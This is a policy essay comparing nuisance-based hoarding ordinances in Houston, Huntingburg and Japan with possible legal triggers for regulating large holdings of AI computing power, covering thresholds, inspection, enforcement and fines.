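# Hoarding laws based on nuisance as a model for limits on accumulating AI computing power

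## Hoarding, frontier compute and four ways to trigger a rule

Hoarding laws are the local housing, fire and health rules that officials use when someone has filled a home with possessions to the point of danger. Most of them let people accumulate things and apply only when the pile becomes unsanitary, a fire risk or a danger to the neighbours. Rules on the computing power behind artificial intelligence are newer, and many of them impose duties once a training run or a data centre passes a fixed size. Anyone drafting a rule for very large holdings of AI chips has to choose between these approaches or combine them. The question is whether a regulator may step in, and on what ground, when a company owns an enormous stock of chips but has hurt nobody.

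The comparison between nuisance-based hoarding laws and limits on AI computing power is not an established legal doctrine, and parts of it fit badly. Its terms also need care, starting with "hoarding", which has two meanings.

### Hoarding as a disorder and as a legal problem

The American Psychiatric Association's *What Is Hoarding Disorder* defines the disorder as persistent difficulty parting with possessions, whatever their value, because the person feels a need to save them and is distressed by letting them go. The clutter must fill living areas enough to compromise their use, and the hoarding must cause major distress or impair daily functioning, including the ability to keep a home safe for oneself and others. The criteria don't specify how many possessions a person must have. About 2.6% of people have the disorder, and the rate is higher among those over 60. Collectors don't meet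 the definition, because they acquire things according to a plan and display them.

A housing inspector looks at the building instead. The City of Boston's *Hoarding in Boston* says its inspectors find blocked pathways and stairs, too many combustible materials "like newspapers", dead smoke alarms, bad wiring, and old food that draws rodents. They write up the code violations and usually give the owner 30 days to fix them. Other agencies also see hoarding in terms of their own duties. For *In an ideal world that would be a multiagency service*, researchers asked organisations that deal with hoarding how they understood it, and a fire and rescue officer described it as anything "going to cause us problems in the event of a fire". Many of the others said their organisations treated hoarding as a problem only when it posed a serious risk to someone or to their property. About 67% of hoarding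 complaints in Massachusetts involve fire hazards, according to a figure cited in *“One Unhealth” approach on fatal consequences of a fire*, a case report on a deadly house fire in Brazil.

Hoarding disorder and code violations often occur separately. A woman with the disorder whose children clear her rooms every month still meets the clinical definition, though she may break no code. A healthy landlord who stores old furniture on the fire stairs does break one. The diagnosis can also slow enforcement. *Hoarding, Housing, and DSM-5* (2015) describes how the disorder's entry into the American diagnostic manual let people who hoard severely ask landlords for reasonable accommodation of a disability. A company that buys chips has no such claim, and nothing else in the psychiatry applies to it, so any lessons for computing power come from how inspectors enforce the codes.

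### Nuisance, abatement and the police power

The housing codes rest on the much older law of public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as health, safety or free passage along a road. Kendrick (2023), in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance*, takes that definition from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, and traces the idea back to medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructed roads and waterways. In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone listed keeping hogs in a market town and making and selling fireworks among common nuisances. Merrill (2023), in the Yale Law Journal Forum, mentions storing gunpowder in cities. That example is closer to accumulating compute, because the owner is only keeping a large amount of gunpowder in a dangerous place and none of it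 has exploded.

To abate a nuisance is to end it. Merrill defines the word as "shut down", whereas the UNC School of Government's *May a City Mow an Overgrown Lot without a Court Order?* defines it as "diminish or eliminate". The difference would matter a good deal to the owner of a data centre. Sometimes the owner does the work. Otherwise, the authorities may do it and bill the owner, though they must generally notify the owner first, and in some cases they need a court order.

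A city's authority to do any of this usually comes from what American lawyers call the police power, which is a government's authority to regulate people and property for the public good. In *The Power of Local Government to Address Problem-Property Issues*, Mulligan (2019) explains how the states hold this power under the Constitution and delegate it to towns and counties. North Carolina's version, as summarized by the UNC School of Government (2018), covers "acts, omissions, or conditions" detrimental to health, safety or welfare. The word "conditions" matters because a condition can exist before anyone is hurt.

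According to Mulligan, a regulation under this power has to be reasonably designed for a legitimate public purpose, and its interference with private property has to be reasonable in degree. An owner burdened by a valid regulation gets no compensation unless the government denies all economic use of the property or occupies it permanently, in which case a court may treat the regulation as a taking and make the government pay. A state legislature could therefore regulate a stock of chips before any injury occurred, provided it could connect the stock to a danger and keep the burden in proportion. Congress has no general police power, so it would have to base a national rule on one of its listed powers, most likely the power over interstate commerce.

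### Computing power as a stock and as a use

"Compute" is short for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and as by far the easiest to govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can find and count the chips. Frontier compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run the most capable models.

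Rules count it in two different units, and the names are confusingly close. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP that went into training a model measures the size of the training run. FLOP/s is a speed: how many of those operations a chip or a building full of chips can perform each second. (Some writers, among them those of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the speed as FLOPS, with a capital S.) The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

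total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week of running at that speed. A single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, while ten thousand chips would need a little over five weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips never sustain their rated speed.

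The largest holdings today far exceed ten thousand chips. In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Colossus 2* (2026), that the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, held the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, newer chips that analysts use as a yardstick. Its combined rated speed is 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. In theory, the site could perform 10²⁵ operations in about an hour and a quarter. It could also answer chatbot queries all year without training any models.

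A drafter therefore has to distinguish holding chips from using them. A holding threshold limits the chips or computing capacity that someone owns or controls. A training threshold limits one use of that capacity, the operations that go into training a single model. Heim and Koessler make the same distinction when they note that a reporting duty for large computing clusters applies to "the mere possession of computing infrastructure", which the owner may use to train models or to run finished ones.

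The line also determines who has to comply. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor use them too. Renting is normal in this industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the compute they use. Big cloud and internet companies own most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and the combined share of the five largest American owners at over 70%. A rule on holdings based only on legal title would cover Google but miss a developer that rents. A rule on training runs would cover that developer but let an owner that only leases out machines grow without limit.

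Which AI data centre is the largest depends on the unit of measurement. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, call Colossus 2 the largest in the world, which is true by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by electric power, and a site in New Carlisle that Anthropic and Amazon share comes first, at about 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2.

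### Four triggers and a stack of newspapers

A trigger is the fact that an official has to show before a legal duty, order or penalty applies. A tenant on the third floor of an apartment building who never throws away a newspaper can illustrate all four kinds that matter here.

The town could forbid residents to keep old newspapers. This rule has an act trigger, meaning it applies to anyone who accumulates them, whatever the amount or effect. An inspector can easily prove a violation by finding one bundle in a cupboard, but the rule also covers a local historian with a tidy archive. It is the hardest of the four to defend as a reasonable use of the police power.

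The town could instead allow up to 200 kilograms of newspapers per apartment. This rule has a quantity trigger, which applies once a measured amount passes a fixed number. The tenant can weigh his papers to check that he complies before an inspection, and two inspectors with the same scales will reach the same answer. But the rule doesn't account for where the papers are, so he may lawfully pile 190 kilograms against the stove, while storing 210 kilograms in steel cabinets is a violation.

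A third version forbids residents to block an exit with stored goods, whatever the goods weigh. Even thirty kilograms in the wrong hallway can break the rule. This rule has a condition trigger, which means it applies when a dangerous state of affairs exists, even if nobody has yet been hurt. The tenant can comply by moving the stacks to another room and keeping every page. This precision makes more work for the town, because someone has to enter the apartment and judge what counts as blocked.

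Finally, the town could wait until a fire starts in the papers and injures the neighbour upstairs, and then make the tenant pay. This is a harm trigger, which applies only after injury or loss. It leaves careful hoarders alone, and the prospect of a lawsuit may persuade a careless one to tidy up. But it does little to restrain a tenant who cannot imagine a fire or could never pay for the damage, and any payment comes only after the neighbour has been hurt.

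Applied to computing power, the same four would look something like this. The rules are invented for illustration.

| Trigger | A compute rule of this kind | What the regulator has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Nobody may acquire AI chips without a licence | That the company acquired some |
| Quantity (holding) | Owners must report once their capacity passes a set number of FLOP/s | The capacity |
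| Quantity (training) | Developers must report once a training run passes a set number of FLOP | The operations in the run |
| Condition | An operator must fix its security if outsiders could steal a dangerous model | The weakness, and what the model can do |
| Harm | A developer pays if its model helps an attacker shut down a hospital | The injury, and the model's part in it |

Actual rules mix these triggers. The UNC School of Government's article on mowing describes an imaginary town that prohibits grass above 18 inches, which is a plain quantity trigger. It contrasts this with the real ordinance of Lumberton, North Carolina, which uses the same height but adds that the growth must be "causing or threatening to cause a hazard" to public health or safety, so an inspector there must establish both the height and the danger. Nuisance law can also use a fixed limit alone, when lawmakers have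 judged in advance that exceeding it is dangerous. The same article quotes a view that a city may regulate conditions that are not yet a nuisance but could become one if left unregulated.

Inspectors can also judge a quantity without a figure. Boston's inspectors do this when they object to "too many" combustible materials, because paper is fuel and more of it makes a worse fire. Much of the argument over compute depends on whether chips resemble paper in this respect. If a big enough stock is dangerous in itself, as gunpowder in a city was, then a holding threshold is a condition trigger with the judgment made in advance. If the danger comes from particular models, uses or lapses in security, the size of the stock at best indicates where to look.

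### Laws that people call harm-based

Most hoarding and nuisance laws are triggered by a condition rather than by harm that has already happened, so the common label "harm-based" is misleading. A Boston inspector who finds blocked stairs does not have to wait for a fire before acting. In 1752 an English plaintiff sued over a neighbour's "hospital" where people deliberately caught smallpox to gain later immunity. According to Kendrick, the plaintiff wanted it stopped before he caught the disease himself. He lost because he had sued in his own name over a public wrong, but the court said the attorney general could bring the same kind of case. When Houston considered a hoarding ordinance, officials wanted clear authority to act when conditions "begin to affect neighbors’ safety", the Associated Press (2014) reported.

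Liability for public nuisance often depends on the defendant's intent or conduct, although Kendrick writes that courts and scholars have long observed that it depends on the condition and not on whether somebody behaved badly in creating it. Under the Restatement, and in many states, a defendant is liable only if the interference was intentional and unreasonable or the conduct was wrongful on some other ground, such as negligence. An interference also counts as intentional if the defendant knew it was substantially certain to result. Rhode Island and New York come closer to judging the condition alone. A town that writes its own ordinance can avoid much of the difficulty over intent and conduct by naming the condition it forbids.

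Hoarding law offers a reason to regulate compute early, provided the official can name the danger. It doesn't support waiting until an AI model has injured people, because it mostly doesn't require harm before officials can act. It also gives little support to a cap on chips, because it contains few fixed limits. Sastry and colleagues reach a similar restriction from the technical side. They advise governments to use compute-based controls only for risks that justify control before harm occurs.

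Danger is harder to identify in a data centre than in an apartment, where a blocked exit is visible from the doorway. Epoch AI can estimate the capacity of Colossus 2 partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, but the pictures do not show what the chips are computing. A regulator with a condition trigger would need another way to find that out.

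## What hoarding ordinances prohibit, and why accumulation alone is usually lawful

The central provision of Houston's 2014 hoarding ordinance bars an occupant from keeping things in a home "of a nature or in a quantity reasonably likely to create a hazard" that threatens people in another home on the same or an adjoining property. This wording comes from the March 2014 draft, City of Houston's *An Ordinance Amending the Code of Ordinances, Houston, Texas, Relating to Hoarding* (2014). City of Houston's *Agenda* (2014) lists the ordinance for 16 April, and the council passed it unanimously. A Houston Chronicle report, *Enforcement of Hoarding Law Hinge on Police* (2014), describes a law with the same coverage and maximum fine as the draft, but anyone borrowing the wording would still need to check it against the current city code.

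### Houston: a hazard to somebody next door

An official can make a case under the ordinance based on either the "nature" or the "quantity" of the items. A few open cans of petrol might qualify by their nature, and ten years of newspapers by their quantity. But the council put no figure on quantity, which matters only through the hazard it creates. The Chronicle report notes that the ordinance doesn't specify how deep the piles must be.

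Under the draft, the pile need only be "reasonably likely" to create a hazard, which is itself a chance of injury. An occupant could therefore break the law before the pile becomes dangerous. Officials who want to enter without permission or a warrant must meet a stricter standard, a reasonable likelihood of serious bodily injury unless the city acts at once.

Under this sentence, the person in danger has to live in another home. It doesn't protect a child in the cluttered apartment, a visitor or a firefighter, although other codes may. The ordinance also covers only properties with two or more dwellings, homes that share an interior wall, and condominiums, so it doesn't apply to a detached house, however dangerous the contents. The reason was partly practical. In *Houston Passes What May Be the Nation's First Anti-Hoarding Law*, Tom Allen, a city attorney who advised the council, told the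 magazine Governing that most of the complaints came from condominiums, and that the city might add single-family homes later if the law went well and there was money.

David Weede, one of the people who had complained, lived in a townhome beside a couple with hundreds of birds and piles of rotting food. The Associated Press reported that rats from their side chewed through his walls and furniture, and that he called the city for nearly eight years. Under the draft's wording, the city could have acted before he suffered this harm, once the food was likely to attract rats.

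In slides for a council committee, City of Houston's *Proposed Ordinance Relating to Hoarding and Related Behaviors* (2014), city officials said that hoarding with "no impact outside the hoarder's own property" would not be unlawful. The draft ordinance is a little stricter, because it also covers hoarding that is reasonably likely to endanger the neighbours. Fifty tins of paint thinner beside a heater would meet that test, even though they have no impact on the family upstairs until they catch fire. Accumulation is therefore lawful under the draft only if it doesn't threaten the neighbours, even if it hasn't affected them so far.

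### Huntingburg: a ban with its conditions in the definition

Huntingburg, a small city in Indiana, passed ordinance 2025-06 after a resident complained about a neighbouring property that had troubled her for 15 years. The draft text forbids owners and occupants to "engage in or permit hoarding", which it defines as an excessive accumulation of tangible personal property that "creates or contributes to" at least one of nine listed conditions. Accumulation alone is therefore not prohibited. The draft doesn't specify whom each condition protects, but this is easy to work out for most of them.

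| Condition in the draft | Who is exposed |
|---|---|
| Fire hazard | Occupant, neighbours, firefighters |
| Blocked access for emergency crews | Occupant and crews |
| Insects, rodents or other vermin | Occupant and neighbours |
| Unsanitary conditions | Occupant, sometimes neighbours |
| Offensive conditions that spoil other people's enjoyment of life or property | Neighbours |
| Breach of property maintenance codes | Depends on the code |
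| Public health hazard | The public |
| Home unfit to live in | Occupant |
| Rooms too cluttered for their intended use | Occupant |

The council passed a version with eight conditions, according to the Dubois County Free Press article *Huntingburg Council passes hoarding ordinance*. The newspaper's list has no separate entry for public health hazards, but it still includes the two conditions at the bottom of the table.

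Those two make Huntingburg's law broader than Houston's. A widow who lives alone in a detached house and has buried her dining table under boxes is no danger to her neighbors. Houston's ordinance doesn't cover her, but under Huntingburg's she may be hoarding, because her dining room can't be used for dining. This test closely follows a standard psychological description of compulsive hoarding, quoted in *Advocacy Strategies to Fight Eviction in Cases of Compulsive Hoarding and Cluttering* (Cobb, Dunn and colleagues, 2007), as living spaces too cluttered for the activities they were designed for. The council therefore made something close to a symptom a violation, though apparently without intending to. Councilman Steve McPherron said that the city was not trying to address the disorder, only the "eight things that affect citizens or neighbors, public safety, whatever", a description that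 is hard to apply to an unusable dining room.

Two other terms give officials discretion. "Contributes to" means that the goods needn't be the sole or even the main cause of the rats. The draft doesn't define "excessive". If it just means enough to produce a listed condition, the word adds nothing. If it means more than that, the city still needs to supply a way to measure excess.

The draft also defines broadly what people may not hoard and where. Tangible personal property is any substance that a person can touch, and the premises can be any parcel of land in the city. A building full of AI chips would meet both definitions. An inspector could act if the machines created a fire hazard or blocked an ambulance, but nothing on the list concerns what the machines compute.

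Ordinances also differ on whether the responsible person must know about the accumulation. Huntingburg's draft has no knowledge requirement for an occupant who hoards. A Texas city code published by eCode360 applies to owners and occupants who "knowingly allow" accumulations that breed insects and rodents or create a public safety hazard. Requiring knowledge protects an absent owner who doesn't know what a tenant is storing. But the city must then prove that knowledge, which could be difficult if one company owns the building and another uses its contents.

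### Japan's trash houses

In Japan, a home overwhelmed by possessions or rubbish is called a *gomi yashiki*, or trash house. The Ministry of the Environment asked every municipality about them and published the results in March 2025 in *令和６年度「ごみ屋敷」に関する調査報告書*. All 1,741 municipalities replied. Of these, 672 had known of at least one case in the previous five years, but only 90 had an ordinance meant to deal with the problem. At least 582 therefore knew of a trash house but had no such ordinance. Some of them rely on the national waste law or on rules for vacant houses, and others prefer visits and persuasion.

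Even the figure of 90 is too high, because the ministry's list includes ordinances on other subjects. Mishima's is about smoking in public facilities, and Shibetsu's is about littered cans and dog droppings. Five of the 90 municipalities have rules only for vacant buildings.

Ordinances that include a definition usually require both accumulated goods and a resulting harm or risk. The fullest example in the report describes a home where garbage or other articles are piled up or scattered and at least one other condition is met: there is a bad smell, there are flies, cockroaches or rats, the pile may collapse or catch fire, or the living environment in or around the home has otherwise badly deteriorated. Other definitions are looser. One covers scattered cans and cigarette butts, or weeds growing out of control, without requiring any further effect. Some municipalities have no definition and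 just require owners to keep their land and buildings clean.

The ministry also asked the 90 municipalities what they consider important in deciding whether their ordinance applies to a home. Eighty-three chose the effect on neighbours and others nearby, 67 smell or pests, 60 the quantity of things, 43 the kind of things, and 12 the resident's need for support. Respondents could choose several answers, so the figures show how many municipalities consider quantity but not how much weight they give it. Two-thirds consider it, which suggests that amount matters, but more consider the effects.

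Officials in Nakano, one of Tokyo's wards, treat the amount of goods as evidence but not as the test. Under Nakano City's *「中野区物品の蓄積等による不良な生活環境の解消に関する条例」運用ガイドライン* (2017), which explains the local ordinance clause by clause, they decide whether goods have "accumulated" by looking at the disturbance to the surroundings as well as the amount. For fire risk, they start with a large quantity of combustible material, then check whether it lights easily, as dry paper and clothing do, whether an outsider could get at it, and whether the resident smokes. They ask the local fire station for help with this. They also consider the zoning and the distance to the next house, so two identical piles could be judged differently in different locations.

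Nakano uses some measurements in the same way. Officials may compare an odour reading with Tokyo's legal standard, though the guidelines warn that the weather can distort the reading.

Nakano's ordinance doesn't apply if the goods stay inside a person's own building and don't affect the surroundings. The guidelines base this on the owner's property rights and right of self-determination. Houston's officials told their council something similar, though the two cities have quite different legal systems. Nakano's ordinance also applies to companies, which are responsible for goods that pile up through their business.

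### Places where keeping things is itself an offence

American cities do sometimes punish storage itself, mostly when it is outdoors. College Station, Texas, makes it an offence to allow "open storage" of commodities and materials in a residential area, even for private use. An official has to find the goods and check the zoning map, but needn't show that anyone is in danger. Houston also fines people for storing tyres improperly or keeping broken refrigerators, according to City of Houston's *avoid common violations*. These fines run up to $2,000, four times the daily maximum for hoarding.

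Cities ban some accumulations because they expect them to become dangerous. One Huntingburg councilman pointed out that old tyres hold water and breed mosquitoes, so a city may reasonably ban a pile of them without first checking for larvae. Cities also regulate accumulation for the sake of appearance. The City of Goshen, Indiana's *Ordinance 5211* (2025) regulates the accumulation of solid waste to prevent pests and fire, health and safety hazards, and also to protect the "aesthetic appearance of neighborhoods". Huntingburg's council members also wanted to protect property values.

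The claim that accumulation alone is lawful holds best for ordinary belongings inside a home. The American evidence for it comes from a handful of ordinances, not a national count like Japan's. The law sometimes restricts possession without proof of danger, and it would be a mistake to tell a legislature otherwise.

### Why lawmakers stop short of a ban

#### Property and privacy

Officials usually mention property rights first. When Huntingburg began considering new rules, its city attorney, Phil Schneider, warned against too tightly restricting people's right to own property, according to the Dubois County Free Press article *Huntingburg hears hoarding, property maintenance concerns from resident*. The preamble to Houston's draft is about balancing the rights of owners and occupants against those of neighbours and the public.

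Property rights are a weaker legal barrier than they sound, since the police power allows reasonable burdens on property. College Station's storage rule imposes a fairly heavy one. But property rights do make a blunt rule harder to justify, because it takes something from careful collectors without making their neighbours any safer.

Privacy explains more, since the strictest rules apply to yards, which anybody can see. But it doesn't keep lawmakers out of the home entirely, because Houston's prohibition expressly covers goods that nobody can see from a public place. Privacy limits inspectors' entry more than it limits what the law can prohibit. A company's data centre is not a home, so its owner would have to make the weaker argument that inspection exposes trade secrets.

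#### No agreed measure of too much

Before the Houston vote, Councilman Michael Kubosh asked how much paper in a home counts as too much, but he didn't get a number. Mayor Annise Parker said enforcement would be largely up to the responding police officers, and the city still had to write internal policies on possible thresholds. Some Japanese officials similarly told the Environment Ministry that no clear indicator exists for deciding what is a trash house, and that they found the decision hard.

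Household goods are a mixture, and a kilogram of magazines doesn't burn like a kilogram of crockery, so any single figure for a whole home would often be wrong.

If an ordinance sets no numerical limit, however, the visiting officer, rather than the council, must decide what "excessive" or "reasonably likely" means in a particular apartment. The resident may not learn the answer until the notice arrives. If a police department then writes thresholds into an internal manual, the law in effect has a numerical limit that the public may not know.

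AI chips are much easier to count than the contents of an apartment, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason not to set a numerical limit on computing power. It is harder to know how well the total indicates danger.

#### One person's junk

Schneider also pointed out that some people treasure what others see as trash. A rule against keeping worthless things would require an official to decide which things are worthless, often over the objections of the only person who wants them.

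Japan's waste law applies only to waste, so officials must decide whether hoarded objects qualify. They consider the objects' condition, how they came to be put out, how people normally handle such things, whether they have a market value and what the possessor intends to do with them. The ministry collected 102 municipal decisions, of which 92 found waste and 10 found things of value. In those 92 cases, the possessor's intention was the most common deciding factor, although under national guidance officials are supposed to judge intention from objective facts, not simply accept the possessor's claims.

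In one case, a resident had filled a rented house to the ceiling with tableware and kimonos taken from rubbish collection points. The resident called them valuable property, but officials classed them as waste. Town staff helped clear the grounds but left the contents of the building until its demolition, because in places the piles were holding it up. In another case, a licensed second-hand dealer had let stock overflow into his living quarters. He attributed the mess to storage costs and his business philosophy, and could show where he planned to sell each item. The officials accepted, at least provisionally, that the goods had value, and could then do little beyond asking him to tidy up. One official said that cities need a system that can deal with valuable goods too.

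In the ministry's survey, 57 of the 90 municipalities said their ordinances cover piles of goods that are not legally waste, and Nakano's applies whether the goods are waste or not. When the test is danger to the surroundings, nobody has to decide whether the goods are worth keeping. This is probably the strongest practical argument for a condition trigger in hoarding law, and it applies to compute with little adjustment. A regulator could accept that the chips in a large data centre are worth billions of dollars and that their owner has plans for all of them, and still ask whether they endanger anyone.

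#### Harm to other people

The exemptions in Houston and Nakano rest on the principle that the authorities may interfere with what people do at home only to protect others. This principle explains why a wall shared with a neighbour matters so much in Houston's draft. But some hoarding rules are partly paternalistic. The preamble of Huntingburg's draft puts the occupants of the home first among the people it is meant to protect, and the Japanese ministry's general description of a trash house includes damage to the resident's own living environment.

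The principle also depends on what counts as harm. Nakano's ordinance covers goods that seriously spoil the view, a standard its guidelines describe as partly subjective. If an ugly view is enough, almost any large outdoor pile affects other people, so the principle excludes very little from regulation. It excludes much more if the harm has to be fire, disease or injury.

A limit on compute would have to rest on danger to outsiders, since no one is likely to argue that a technology company needs protection from its own stockpile. Critics of chip limits can say that processors in a locked building are like the goods that Nakano doesn't regulate. Supporters can reply that the processors have a fast connection to the outside world and that a model's effects extend beyond the property. The ordinances show that the two sides would have to argue about whether the stockpile endangers outsiders,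 but they don't settle which side is right.

#### Disability law

In the United States, the Fair Housing Amendments Act, the federal law against disability discrimination in housing, protects people whose hoarding amounts to a disability. Cobb, Dunn and their co-authors explain how tenants can use this protection. Under a model landlord and tenant law that many states have adopted, a tenant who breaks the housekeeping rules has 14 days to fix the problem, or the landlord can end the tenancy on 30 days' notice. A tenant with a hoarding disability can ask for a reasonable accommodation, which normally means more time to clear the home.

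In *Douglas v. Kriegsfeld Corporation* (2005), a court in Washington, DC required a pause in an eviction as an accommodation, although the tenant had asked for it after the deadline for fixing the problem. The argument can also apply to cities. In *McGary v. City of Portland* (2004), a homeowner claimed an accommodation when the city enforced its code against him. Cobb and colleagues wrote as advocates, for lawyers who defend tenants, but they accept that landlords have solid legal grounds to act against hoarding tenants.

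Disability law therefore does little to explain why cities don't ban accumulation. A tenant could ask for extra time under either a fixed limit or a rule about hazards, but she wouldn't gain a permanent right to keep the pile under either. Disability law does affect how ordinances are worded and how quickly they are enforced. A ban on accumulation itself would come close to penalising hoarding disorder, which is defined by difficulty in parting with things. Jeff Szymanski of the International OCD Foundation, who criticised Houston's law, told Governing that he had no issue with a public safety ordinance but objected to calling it an anti-hoarding one.

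### How early the laws allow officials to act

Apart from the outdoor storage rules, the laws described here mostly have condition triggers, which apply at different points before an injury. Huntingburg's inspector can act only when one of the listed conditions already exists, though a fire hazard counts even without a fire. Nakano's officials can act on a risk of collapse, but under the guidelines they should keep monitoring the site and record the height and type of the goods and whether anything holds them in place. Houston can act earliest, because its wording requires only that a hazard be likely.

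An AI company could cite these ordinances to insist that a regulator identify who is at risk. Suppose a legislature copied Houston's wording and banned computing capacity of a nature or in a quantity likely to endanger outsiders. In its first case, the regulator would have to show that danger was likely. A fire officer can explain to a judge how a room full of newspaper burns, and few people would dispute it. Experts on AI still disagree about how dangerous a given stock of chips is, so the same wording would be much harder to enforce against a data centre.

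## How hoarding cases are found, inspected and resolved

Most hoarding cases begin with a complaint from someone who lives nearby. Japan's Ministry of the Environment asked the 672 municipalities that knew of trash houses how they mainly learned of them, and allowed several answers. Of these, 602 named reports from residents, 243 named their own patrols or other checks, 141 named relatives and 115 named the occupant. *Assessment of Critical Health and Safety Risks in Homes where Hoarding is Prevalent* (Larkin, Bratiotis and Woody, 2023) cites an estimate that only about 5% of cases start with the person who hoards asking for help.

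Complaints miss many hoarding cases. Boston usually gets four or five hoarding reports a year, but at the disorder's usual rate, more than ten thousand residents would have it. Many of them break no code, but very likely more than five have blocked exits. One Japanese municipality suspected that neighbours stay silent because they don't want trouble with the occupant.

Houston has tried to rely less on complaints about apartment buildings. According to the Defender Network, a newer ordinance puts a building into a mandatory inspection programme once it has 10 or more code violations within six months. Council member Tiffany Thomas said tenants often feared retaliation if they spoke up. The threshold counts dangerous conditions that inspectors have already found, not possessions. Someone still has to report the first few violations, and the city identified its first 25 problem properties partly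 from calls to its complaint line and the police.

### Getting through the door

A complaint may prompt an official to visit a home, but it does not give them the right to enter. Houston's March 2014 draft, *Hoarding and Related Behaviors*, requires written or verbal permission from an occupant. Without it, the official must ask a magistrate for a warrant, using an affidavit that describes the home and the facts suggesting a violation. Those facts may come from other people, so a neighbour's account of smells and rats could be enough. If the magistrate finds probable cause, the official may inspect the home, take photographs and collect samples. Interfering with the inspection is an offence.

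Huntingburg's officers can cite what they see from a public street or alley, or what they find with the owner's consent, the Dubois County Free Press reported. If the owner refuses in a severe case, officers can ask a court for an inspection warrant.

Houston's mayor, Annise Parker, valued the ordinance largely because it "gets us in the door". She said officials had previously found it easiest to justify entry when they could show an immediate threat of animal abuse. The Associated Press reported one such case, in which David Weede complained about rats for years before the authorities forced their way into his neighbour's home because her animals were in danger.

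In an emergency, a Houston official can enter at any time without permission or a warrant. The draft lets the official stay only long enough to find out whether the hazard exists, and requires a record of the visit. This clause does not authorise the official to clear the property. For a building in imminent danger, another part of the city code, quoted in Houston-Galveston Area Council's *Dangerous Building Presentation* (2015), requires the responsible director to order immediate action without notifying the owner.

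Some tenants have much less control over who enters their homes. For *Beyond individual factors* (2024), Liao, Varcoe and colleagues followed fire inspectors through Vancouver's single-room hotels, where poor tenants typically rent a room of 100 square feet or less. Building staff open the doors with a master key. They said they gave notice of inspections, but some tenants said they had less than a day's notice or none.

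### Warning, deadline and fine

Under Houston's draft, an official can issue a citation only if the violation remains after a written warning and "a reasonable opportunity to cure". The draft doesn't set a number of days. Sergeant Mike Hill, who had handled such cases for the police, told the council that severe ones can't be fixed in one trip and are "always going to be months", according to *Enforcement of Hoarding Law Hinge on Police*.

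Huntingburg allows 30 days to comply with a cleanup order. Bayside, a municipality in Melbourne, usually allows 21, but its officials use the order mainly to start a conversation with the occupant. According to *An Analysis of Fire Incidents Involving Hoarding Households* (Lucini, Monk and Szlatenyi, 2009), the council usually ends up extending the deadline, helping with the work or letting the occupant pay a cleaning company later.

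Officials in Vancouver used this discretion unevenly. Liao and colleagues found that tenants in single-room hotels got one week to clear their rooms, while people elsewhere in the city got more time (seven weeks in one example) and a visit from a health worker. Some staff blamed budget cuts and others said the hotel tenants already had plenty of services, but nobody gave a clear explanation. Tenants whose rooms hadn't improved enough by the second reinspection received a "do not occupy" notice, which often led to eviction.

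The next step is a fine, which Houston's draft sets at $200 to $500 on conviction, with each day a separate offence. Huntingburg charges $50 for the first offence and $100 for each further day. If a violation lasted 60 days past the deadline, Huntingburg's fines would total $5,950, and Houston's would total $12,000 to $30,000 if the city prosecuted every day. Fines that might use up a pensioner's savings would hardly matter to a company with a billion dollars' worth of chips.

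Officials don't expect to collect much in fines. Parker said the goal was never to write a citation, and the draft includes a request for prosecutors to consider that mental illness may be a cause of the violation. Relatives and social workers can cite the fine when they ask the occupant to accept help.

### Appeal and removal

Anyone who receives a violation notice in Huntingburg has 10 days to appeal in writing to the city's Board of Public Works and Safety. Houston's draft has no appeal clause, so an occupant who disagreed would have to contest the citation in municipal court. By contrast, Houston's newer apartment ordinance gives landlords 15 days to appeal a high-risk designation to an impartial hearing officer, who must decide within 30 business days.

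The last step is for the authorities to remove the goods and bill the occupant. Houston's draft doesn't authorise this, but it cites a Texas law on unsafe buildings. That law requires a city to warn that it will vacate, secure, remove or demolish the building, or relocate the occupants, if nobody takes the ordered action in a reasonable time. Bayside's council can send in a contractor, bill the occupant and sue for the money, but it prefers not to.

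Japanese officials rarely clear a home against the occupant's will. Of the 151 municipalities that had removed rubbish from a property, 150 did so with the consent of the occupant or another responsible person. The occupant does not always pay. Of the 171 municipalities that answered a question about clearance costs, 87 said the occupant paid, 48 said there was no charge and 36 said the municipality or prefecture paid. Several municipalities doubted that they could recover the cost of a forced clearance. One worried about moral hazard if residents came to expect the town hall to clean up eventually.

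### Results from Japan

The ministry also asked the 90 municipalities with ordinances which powers they had and how often they had used them in the previous five years.

| Measure | Municipalities with the power | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 68 | 541 |
| Advice or guidance | 71 | 391 |
| Support | 25 | 145 |
| Formal recommendation | 74 | 13 |
| Order | 63 | 9 |
| Compulsory removal | 45 | 4 |
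| Publication of the case | 42 | 3 |
| Fine | 23 | 1 |
| Other | 10 | 4 |

Investigation, guidance and support make up 97% of the 1,111 measures. Half of these municipalities can clear a home by force, but they did so only four times in total. The threat of force may have persuaded occupants to cooperate, or officials may have disliked using it. Some told the ministry that penalties suit few of the people involved, who are often ill, isolated or short of money, and that a forced clearance doesn't stop the hoarding from starting again.

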